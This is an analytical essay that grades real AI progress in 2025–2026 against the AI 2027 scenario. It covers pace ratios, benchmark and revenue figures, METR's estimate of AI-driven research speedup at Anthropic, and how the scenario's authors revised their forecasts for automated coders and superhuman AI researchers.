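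Part of the bend could also be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If a model splits a file into 300 short tokens and has a loss of 0.91 per token, its total loss is 273. A model that predicts the file equally well with 270 longer tokens has a loss of 1.01 per token and looks worse. If uncorrected, such a change would hide some of the progress made between 2023 and 2025 and make the later fall look steeper. Zvi raises this possibility and reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though Zvi doubts it. The change would not explain the fall from GPT-5.2 onwards unless OpenAI changed its method again.

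Comparing OpenAI's loss with Anthropic's would be harder still, since each lab has its own test data and mix of training data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made this objection to Pachocki's proposal that labs use perplexity to set shared limits on development. This matters less when tracking one lab over time. Training for the test is also much less likely to affect loss on private code than a public benchmark score, so OpenAI's record is useful independent evidence that AI progress sped up in 2026.

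The cause may differ from the one METR found at Anthropic. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, though it adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Pachocki thinks this could change suddenly. After OpenAI's models began solving one open mathematical problem after another, he thought a similar run of discoveries in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027.

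OpenAI's explanation is compatible with METR's 80% figure, because OpenAI was describing pretraining over most of 2026 and METR was describing Anthropic's overall progress in October. But neither company has published a breakdown by cause, so readers have to either choose between two insiders' judgements or accept that the labs differ.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a staff survey that asked researchers what their team would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40% of the team's headcount and 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as productive as the full team without agents, the labour uplift is 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

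The two answers together also give an estimate of how much labour and compute matter. In a Cobb-Douglas model with exponents that add to 1, losing 40% of staff slows research as much as losing 30% of compute if labour's exponent is 0.41, slightly above the range in Kwa's model. With that exponent, agents would make a team's research about 23% faster. These are stated preferences about a short period, and researchers might misjudge how much losing colleagues or chips would slow them down. But the answers are consistent with OpenAI's view that automation had caused only a smaller part of its acceleration.

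## How events compare with the scenario's timetable

AI 2027 attaches dates to benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and research speed, so its authors can compare the pace of real events with the scenario's. They published gradings in February and August 2026. Each gave the overall pace as a percentage of the scenario's, a figure that depends a good deal on which measures are included.

### How the authors calculate a pace ratio

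A pace ratio is the speed of actual progress on a measure divided by the speed the scenario depicts. A ratio of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as in the scenario.

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives it as $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and $500 billion in October. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June. So:

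pace ratio = months the scenario took / months reality took = (2 to 3) / 6 ≈ 0.33 to 0.5

The exact value depends on which day in June one picks. Lifland has given it as 0.44.

A pace ratio can also convert the scenario's dates into projected real dates. The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months would take 32, moving the start to December 2027. Superintelligence, which the scenario dates to December 2027, would likewise move to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, and with that adjustment the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

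### Why the total rose from 65% to between 70 and 90%

The February grading covered 15 quantitative predictions, seven of them about compute. Averaging within each category and then across categories put progress at 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace, which the grading summarised as roughly 65%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Compute explains much of the gap because the authors judged its growth to be mostly on schedule. If the seven compute predictions had averaged 1, the other eight would have averaged only 0.53. The authors prefer the lower total because they are less uncertain about how much compute labs will have than about what labs will achieve with it. That is sensible, but it gives more weight to their estimate of AI's effect on research speed, which nobody can observe directly.

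In August, AI Futures put the pace at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's. Taken at face value, this would mean events had sped up. Ten months at 65% cover 6.5 months of the scenario, and sixteen months at 80%, the midpoint of the August range, cover 12.8. The six months between the gradings would therefore have covered 6.3 months of the scenario, slightly faster than the scenario's own pace.

But the authors had also changed the list of measures. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, left out the budget of the leading Chinese lab for lack of data, and graded the research speedup from public and internal models separately. The mid-2025 benchmarks included one of the slowest results in the first grading, so removing them probably raised the total regardless of any change in pace. The difference between the two percentages is therefore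 not a reliable measure of how much the pace changed.

In August, the scenario was furthest off on public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the authors use. They wonder whether they chose the wrong survey, since AI seems much more prominent to them than a year earlier.

### Coding benchmarks and the AI Digest survey

The result that fell behind the timetable was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people have checked for errors. In the scenario, the best score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

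An early outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more generous, concluding that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. That can't be right for SWE-bench, where the best score was still below the prediction at the end of the year, at 81%.

Forecasters who took AI Digest's survey before the scenario came out made a similar mistake, with a median forecast of 88% for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of all 421 participants. Most were fairly new to AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

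| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
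| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Participants expected SWE-bench scores to rise quickly because labs train for the benchmark and because scores usually climb fast once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch AI finds those reasons sound and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. Faulty questions probably don't fully explain this, since the models Epoch AI has tested have together solved 87% of the problems, though no single model has solved that many.

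Progress matched or beat the median forecast on the four benchmarks other than SWE-bench, and the top OSWorld score ended the year above the 65% that AI 2027 had predicted for mid-2025 agents. The slow progress on SWE-bench is therefore weak evidence that AI in general fell behind the scenario's timetable. On RE-Bench, which is closer to AI research, the forecast was almost exactly right, although the final score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks and other models might have done better.

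People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts as those who expected them later, so a year of benchmark scores gave little evidence about which group was right about the longer run.

### One time horizon, two pace ratios

In February 2026, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the scenario's pace, depending on which curve the measurements are compared with.

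The 1.04 figure comes from the April 2025 timelines model. The AI Futures Project took a central example from the simulations in which the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, and adjusted it for METR's revised set of tasks. The 0.66 figure comes from the graph the authors had circulated, which titotal criticised for not matching the model and which the authors now say contained an error. The higher ratio is the fairer test of the published model, while the lower one better tests what most readers saw. If the authors had used their newer model in April 2025, the ratio would have fallen between the two.

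Progress that was on pace in February would have to speed up to stay on pace, because the central curve steepens. By the end of 2026, the curve reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. A version of the scenario built with the newer model reaches about a year.

Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. The only estimates for the models of autumn 2026 are indirect. They are based on a model's ECI score and assume that the horizon doubles with every five points. According to Naam, these estimates are 33 times the 16 minutes he calculates for real research tasks at OpenAI, or about nine hours. If so, the horizon has doubled about every 3.7 months since March 2025, when it was 15 minutes. At that rate, growing from nine hours to 120 hours would take nearly four more doublings, or about 14 months. The time horizon has therefore probably fallen behind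 even the more favourable curve, although its growth has not slowed.

Naam argues that the original AI 2027 forecast overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. He acknowledges that perhaps a factor of ten comes from the forecast's use of METR's scale, which isn't based on how long specialists take. The rest of the discrepancy is harder to explain.

### Why software uplift scored 17%

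The scenario's central quantity is how much AI speeds up a lab's software progress, and the February grading gave this a pace ratio of only 0.17. Newman argued on the blog Second Thoughts that this result should have received much more attention. He considered the speedup the most important part of the forecast and argued that the 65% total mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice.

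Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the ratio was as low as 17% because they had lowered their estimate of uplift in April 2025 but still measured progress from the old starting point. They had not found that uplift was 17% of what they predicted. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for the start of the scenario.

In the scenario, AI speeds up software progress by about 13% in April 2025 and by 50% in early 2026, nearly four times as much. Suppose the revised estimates for those dates were 4% and 16%, figures invented for illustration. The speedup would also have quadrupled, so its growth rate would match the scenario's. But the scenario passes 16% only a month or two after it starts, so the pace ratio after ten months would be about 0.15.

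Newman accepted the explanation and corrected his post. The reply removes the impression that AI's contribution had hardly grown, but his larger point still holds, since AI was helping research much less in early 2026 than it does in the scenario. A lab where AI adds 16% is in a very different position from one where it adds 50%, even if both figures are rising equally fast. Lifland also noted that the estimate is an educated guess. Revising it can change the pace ratio a lot without any new event.

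### Revenue and valuation

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Lifland has said that in the February grading, revenue and valuation averaged 80% of the scenario's pace. Valuation was at 44%, so revenue must have been at about 116%.

Participants in AI Digest's survey underestimated revenue by a factor of almost two. Epoch AI found that the survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Many assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year. Even tripling from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, compared with the actual $30.4 billion.

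Revenue stayed ahead of the scenario in 2026. The scenario has the leading company at $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, which is a yearly rate of $68 billion.

Anthropic's valuation has nearly caught up with the scenario's timetable. The authors have given two figures for the end of 2026, $2.5 trillion and $3 trillion. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 4 December, a higher share price put it at about $2.2 trillion. The scenario passes $1 trillion in April 2026, and assuming steady growth from there, the pace ratio is about 0.9. Investors can change this ratio more in two weeks than a lab's work can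 in months. A week after the offering, when the shares had briefly fallen below their initial price, the same calculation would have given a little under 0.8.

Kokotajlo told Newman that revenue matters because it is fairly directly related to what AI can do in the real world. Newman replied that revenue is enormous for such a young technology but small for systems as capable as the benchmark scores imply, which suggests that businesses find AI hard to put to use. Both readings fit the revenue figures, but neither is much evidence about the speed of research, because customers can pay for a useful model whether or not it helps its makers build the next one.

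### Is AI's contribution five months ahead?

The comparison most favourable to the scenario came in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which it described as five months ahead of AI 2027.

This looks wrong at first, because the scenario has an uplift of 1.9 by the end of 2026, which is higher than 1.7. But the 1.9 applies only to software, and the 1.7 applies to AI progress as a whole, including the part that comes from more computing power. With the AI Futures Project's even split between compute and algorithms, the scenario's multipliers convert as follows:

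| Point in the scenario | Software multiplier | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| End of 2026 | 1.9 | 1.45 |
| January 2027, with the latest Agent-1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| January 2027, with Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027, with Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |

If software accounts for half of progress, an overall acceleration of 1.7 corresponds to a software multiplier of 2.4. The scenario reaches that multiplier in January 2027, when OpenBrain moves from Agent-1 to Agent-2. Anthropic would therefore be only two months ahead of the scenario counting from November, or three counting from October, when METR's investigation ended. If software's share were 63%, the multiplier would be 2.1 and the date would still be about January.

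By April 2027, five months after November, the scenario's overall acceleration is above 2.5. The simple conversion would give a five-month lead only if Anthropic had reached 1.7 by August, or if software accounted for less than a quarter of progress. The claim that there is a lead is better supported than the claim that it is five months.

Whether Anthropic appears ahead of or behind the scenario also depends on METR's central estimates. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If progress were three times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.4 times as fast as before. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of 3/1.4, or about 2.14, which corresponds to a software multiplier of about 3.3. The same calculation for an acceleration of 1.3 gives a multiplier of about 1.5. The scenario's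 multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and passes 3.3 around February 2027, so Anthropic could be most of a year behind the scenario or about three months ahead of it.

AI's share of the acceleration matters just as much. Suppose progress did double in speed but AI caused only 40% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then be 1.6 times as fast as before, so AI would be speeding it up by 2/1.6, or 1.25 times, again the scenario's level for early 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers extra computing power for experiments a likely cause of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different use of chips. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and adds that Anthropic was partly catching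 up with its competitors.

Still, 1.7 is much higher than well-informed people had expected. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. The scenario's 1.45 for the end of the year was above that range, and METR's central estimate is higher still.

### Events that are harder to score

Many of AI 2027's predictions are qualitative. The authors thought most of those for 2025 were on schedule, including the prediction that agents would impress in demonstrations but often fail in practice. They had expected the leading lab to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found a lead of zero to two months among the top American companies.

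For 2026, the authors consider the section on coding automation very accurate and the next one, in which China's government takes control of its AI industry, more of a miss. They saw no sign of such a takeover by August, though China's best models were about seven months behind, close to the scenario's six. Security at Anthropic and OpenAI also fell short of the scenario. The authors did not think either lab could keep out current AI agents, let alone the criminal groups and insiders that the scenario's OpenBrain has learned to resist by then.

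Researchers' daily work looks fairly similar to what the scenario describes. The scenario compares Agent-1 to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management, and by January 2027 every OpenBrain researcher manages a team of AIs. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. Yet the agents failed at more than half of research tasks that take people two to four hours, and OpenAI describes humans as central to the work.

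FutureSearch was the most sceptical contributor to the original timelines forecast. Six months after publication, FutureSearch (2025) recalled that it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. In April 2026, its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) described an "unnerving number of parallels" and brought FutureSearch's median forecast for the superhuman coder forward by one year, to 2031.

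Most of those parallels concern security and politics. In the scenario, Agent-1 becomes a good hacker because it has learned to code, and Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws had emerged in the same way. Anthropic then gave the model to only about 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself. In the scenario, the American military begins to hire OpenBrain in late 2026. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon more than a year earlier, in July 2025.

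Other matches are looser. FutureSearch compares the scenario's sidelining of employees who sympathise with AI safety to the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic, which a judge blocked. Readers who already know what happened can match many lines in a long story to real events, and FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details were right. These events are good evidence that the authors understood how governments and labs would behave, but much weaker evidence about how quickly AI can take over research.

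### What the record implies for the speedup assumptions

The scenario's largest speedups, from Agent-3 onwards, are dated 2027 and so can't be checked yet. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that events are ahead of the original timetable but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 at a little under 50%. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Tadepalli accepts that AI may be automating AI research. But METR's findings, according to Tadepalli, don't show whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel in other fields, where the necessary data may be slow to collect.

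| Observation | Bearing on the speedup assumptions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR's central estimate for Anthropic, October 2026 | Fits | It implies a software multiplier of about 2.4, above the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026 |
| Researchers directing many agents at OpenAI | Fits, weakly | The scenario expects this way of working, but heavy use may bring little extra progress |
| Revised estimates of uplift in 2025 | Contradicts the starting level | AI helped research less than the scenario assumed, though its contribution may have grown as fast |
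| 80% success only on very short research tasks at OpenAI and Google | Contradicts the forecast of task lengths | The scenario's curve is more than 100 times too high, although part of the gap comes from METR's scale |
| OpenAI's view that automation caused a smaller part of its acceleration | Contradicts a large speedup at every leading lab | It concerns pretraining over most of 2026, so AI's share could have been higher by the end |
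| SWE-bench Verified at 74.5% instead of 85% | Cannot decide | Other benchmarks rose faster than forecasters expected, and none of them measures research speed |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Cannot decide | The pace ratio depends on the curve, and METR has too few long tasks for the newest models |
| Revenue ahead and valuation slightly behind | Cannot decide | Customers and investors can value AI that does little to speed up research |
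| Multipliers of 4 to 5 for a superhuman coder and 25 for a superhuman AI researcher | Cannot decide yet | No lab has reported an AI that meets either definition |

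## How the authors revised their forecasts

In 2025, the AI 2027 authors moved their forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 they moved them to earlier ones. By November 2026 they expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, as it does in the scenario. They also changed which milestone they forecast, and press reports often called several different milestones AGI.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Where the authors use it |
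|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | All coding as well as the lab's best engineer, 30 times faster and in many copies | AI 2027 and its April 2025 forecasts |
| Automated Coder (AC) | All coding, so that a lab would sooner dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Coding forecasts since December 2025 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | All AI research, as well as the best human researcher | The main forecast of November 2026 |
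| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts | What the authors mean when they write "AGI" |

The AC is a somewhat easier target than the SC. It only has to get as much coding done by itself as today's human coders would without AI, while an SC must also be far faster. The authors' medians for each milestone were:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
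|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | – | 2030 | – |
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

Brendan Halstead, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, published his first forecasts of his own in August 2026.

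### The AI Futures Model in three stages

The AI Futures Model, released on 30 December 2025, replaced the separate timelines and takeoff models of April 2025 with a single simulation. It uses the same formulas throughout, but the main source of progress changes as AI passes each milestone.

The first stage ends with the AC. The model estimates how much effective compute an AC requires, based on METR's time-horizon trend and a guess at the horizon an AC needs. It then simulates how quickly a lab reaches that amount. Shortages of chips, money or recruits can slow the lab down, and AI's help with research can speed it up. Time horizons may also grow faster than exponentially as AI improves.

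In December, that last assumption shifted the AC by five years under Kokotajlo's settings, from 2034 with plain exponential growth to 2029 with superexponential growth. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, even plain exponential growth put the AC in 2030. Forecasting AI Futures later tested an extreme doubling time of one month, with the other settings at their defaults, and the model put the SAR in January 2027.

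In the second stage, AI has automated coding but people still have better research taste. The time from AC to SAR depends on how much automated coding speeds up research when chips are scarce, how good the AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves.

The third stage begins once AI does all the research. More coding labour then adds little because the lab lacks the chips to run more experiments, so further acceleration depends mainly on research taste. The AI Futures Project describes this stage with b, the time each doubling of the AI R&D progress multiplier takes divided by the time the previous doubling took, if only taste improves. When b is below 1, progress keeps accelerating without new chips.

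In the AI 2027 takeoff model, b, the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's, was about 0.7. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take 17 months. With Lifland's settings, the new model's median b was 1.2, which would stretch five doublings to 45 months, but b was below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The new model also includes a lab's continuing chip purchases, which the old takeoff model ignored, so its takeoffs are faster than b alone implies.

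### Why the model moved coding automation to the 2030s

Lifland's median settings in the April 2025 time-horizon model put the SC in January 2027 with superexponential growth and in September 2028 with exponential growth. His settings in the new model put it in December 2031, which is three to five years later. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
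|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates of other parameters, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in chips and research staff | 1 year |
| Treating compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay comes from diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. But faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. If research effort was already growing exponentially, permanently doubling it raises efficiency by a fixed factor, and growth then returns to its old rate. With the earlier illustrative β of 2, which measures how quickly discoveries get harder, that factor is the square root of 2, or about 1.4.

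The rest of the two years comes from lower estimates of how much AI helps when it is only partway to an SC. About half of this reduction comes from correcting the coding mistake the authors disclosed in December, and the other half from a less optimistic way of filling in the intermediate values.

The authors attribute only 0.6 years of the delay to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected, and most of the rest to better modelling. Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's. In April 2025 he chose 2030 for the SC, over a year later than his preferred version of the old model suggested, because he distrusted that model. He then put the AC in 2032, again later than the new model's output, to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

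The coverage left out most of this. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, attributes the change to slower progress than expected. Kokotajlo encouraged that reading by writing on X that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in AI 2027. In Japan, 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* puts the model's date for the AC under a headline about AGI and blames the delay on power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply. But in the authors' breakdown, slower growth in chips and staff together accounts for only one year of the five.

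The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that American policy rested on a fantasy. He was right that the authors now expected AGI later. But they had given 2027 less than even odds when they published the scenario. Their forecast had moved two years because of a modelling error, and it could move back just as easily.

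### The reversal of April 2026

It began to move back within three months. As Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained, agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected. Kokotajlo moved his median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI came forward by about a year and a half. They gave four main reasons:

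1. They switched to METR's revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1.
2. They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
3. They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland).
4. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years of work to one.

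The first three overlap, since the revised tasks and new models account for much of the shorter doubling time. The fourth is a judgement about what an AC needs.

A plain exponential shows roughly how much each change matters. Going from the 70-minute horizon of February 2026 to three years of work takes 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at the old rate. Going to one year of work takes 10.7 doublings, or 43 months at the new rate. About 18 of the 25 months saved come from the faster doubling and the rest from the lower target. Kokotajlo's forecast moved by less than 25 months, probably because the later doublings in his model were already faster.

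The revision also went against his expectations. In December he had thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because labs had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning and he expected further scaling to get harder once it took up most of their training compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues also mentioned the growth of Claude Code, which reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. Some lab researchers they respected still predicted automated AI research sooner than they did, but they gave this only a little weight because many other researchers expect it later.

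### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

By August the AI Futures Project no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. Nobody knew what horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project preferred a method based on coding uplift, because it had a clearer idea of how large the uplift would be when an AC arrives.

The simplest version extrapolates uplift minus 1, which is the extra speed AI provides. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so uplift itself cannot have grown at a steady exponential rate from the beginning, but the extra part could have. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

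log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows what the date depends on:

| Change | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 13 | September 2027 |
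| Present uplift is 1.04, the low end of METR's raw trial results | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |

The method works as the authors intended, because the forecast date hardly depends on how much uplift an AC needs. When the forecast was based on time horizons, Lifland's uncertainty about the target horizon alone could move the date by more than four years. But the result now depends on two quantities that are difficult to measure.

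The doubling time is based on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the typical answer rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The speedup beyond 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. Correcting for Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's usual trend, lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

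He argues that even if staff exaggerate, the growth is real unless they now exaggerate much more than before, which may well be the case. If the first answer was accurate but the true figure for Mythos Preview was 1.75, Greenblatt's estimate for research engineering, the same correction gives a doubling time of about eight months, and the AC arrives in mid-2029. In December, Kokotajlo had wished for a high-quality uplift study every six months, but the August forecast used the same idea without those studies.

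The full model adds AI's effect on its own development and lets the doubling time shorten as AI becomes able to do more of the work, so Kokotajlo's final median was six months earlier than the simple calculation's. The model's third method extrapolates the leading lab's revenue, which has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The authors then guess how much the lab will be earning when an AC arrives. They trust this method less than the uplift method, partly because revenue also depends on profit margins and the share of compute a lab uses to serve customers.

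The three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's estimates, which made him somewhat more confident. However, he chose the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views. The three forecasters still disagreed widely. Lifland's 80% interval for the AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

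The authors also clarified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier versions had been unclear about whether the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing it down.

### The update of 10 November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues announced that they now expected an SAR in 2027, unless someone substantially and deliberately slowed AI development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Lifland's median forecast for the SAR had moved about three years earlier in less than three months.

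The authors calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. The result suggested that something was wrong with the model, so they also tried several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | What it assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
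| Research taste | Progress continues at its recent rate without accelerating further | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty |
| Labour uplift | Uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | The share of R&D tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each point on the ECI adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI helped a year ago |
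| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software progress can feed on itself without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The filtered version keeps only simulations whose speedup matches METR's estimate. It gives the earliest date because AI already has good research taste in most of the remaining simulations. In the median case, AI matched a typical human researcher by September 2026. These simulations also allow automation to speed up progress further, which the research-taste extrapolation does not.

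The authors then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the SAR later, because most of the simulations that reached 1.7 in November had been accelerating more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. Even that rise is fast, since the speedup above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months.

All the methods except Davidson's point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but they are not independent, because most of them use Anthropic's capability scores, its staff's estimates or its account of what it has automated. If Anthropic is unusual, or if those figures share a bias, the dates based on them will all be wrong in the same direction.

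Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence why their model had failed, but they considered both wrong parameter values and wrong equations. One of their leading possible explanations was how the model treats coding by AI that is close to the AC milestone. The uplift extrapolation implies that each recent gain in capability raised uplift by a larger factor than the one before. They called the analysis highly preliminary and said they had published quickly because the topic was urgent.

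### How much one report can support

The METR report was the biggest reason for the update. It covers one company, which removed much of the evidence, and METR would not have been surprised if progress had sped up by only 1.3 times. Filtering for a speedup of 1.7 times shows what the authors' model implies if that estimate is right, but not how likely the estimate is to be right.

The authors' August model gave a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7, or odds of 24 to 1 against. Someone who fully trusted the model should think such a speedup more likely than not only if METR's findings were more than 24 times as probable with the speedup as without it. METR's report is hardly such strong evidence, because its range of uncertainty is so wide. The authors had good reason to distrust their model, which had already been too slow in April, but the size of their update depends on how much they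 distrust it. Lifland's habit of adding time for unknown errors had improved his forecasts with the 2025 model but made them worse with this one.

METR's independence also matters because the public has to rely on its judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of the assessment's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must withdraw. None of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR acknowledges that some have strong social ties to lab staff.

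Better public data, published eight days after the update, suggested a smaller speedup. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI. Epoch AI's estimate for the industry since late 2024 was 14 points a year. The two figures come from different versions of the index and their periods overlap, but taken at face value they imply that progress was only 1.17 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times at Anthropic. Even if AI caused all of that increase, it would be within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had predicted for 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026, but the company attributes only a smaller part of that to automation.

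OpenAI's researchers also described a different level of research taste from the one in the filtered simulations. Those working on safety and the later stages of training said that people had supplied all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining researchers had developed some ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Staff still thought they were better at choosing promising directions, although one pretraining specialist doubted that this would last. The best model's lead over human experts on TasteVal came on tasks with a score to improve, while OpenAI's researchers also have to decide what is worth working on.

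Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with the direction of the update. But he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome instead of a realistic possibility. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028.

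Zvi was also puzzled that one report had changed so many minds, because six weeks earlier Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. He thought people who made large updates in November should have made most of them months before. The criticism is fair, but it is also a reason to think the forecasters' update depends less on METR's redacted evidence than it seems to.

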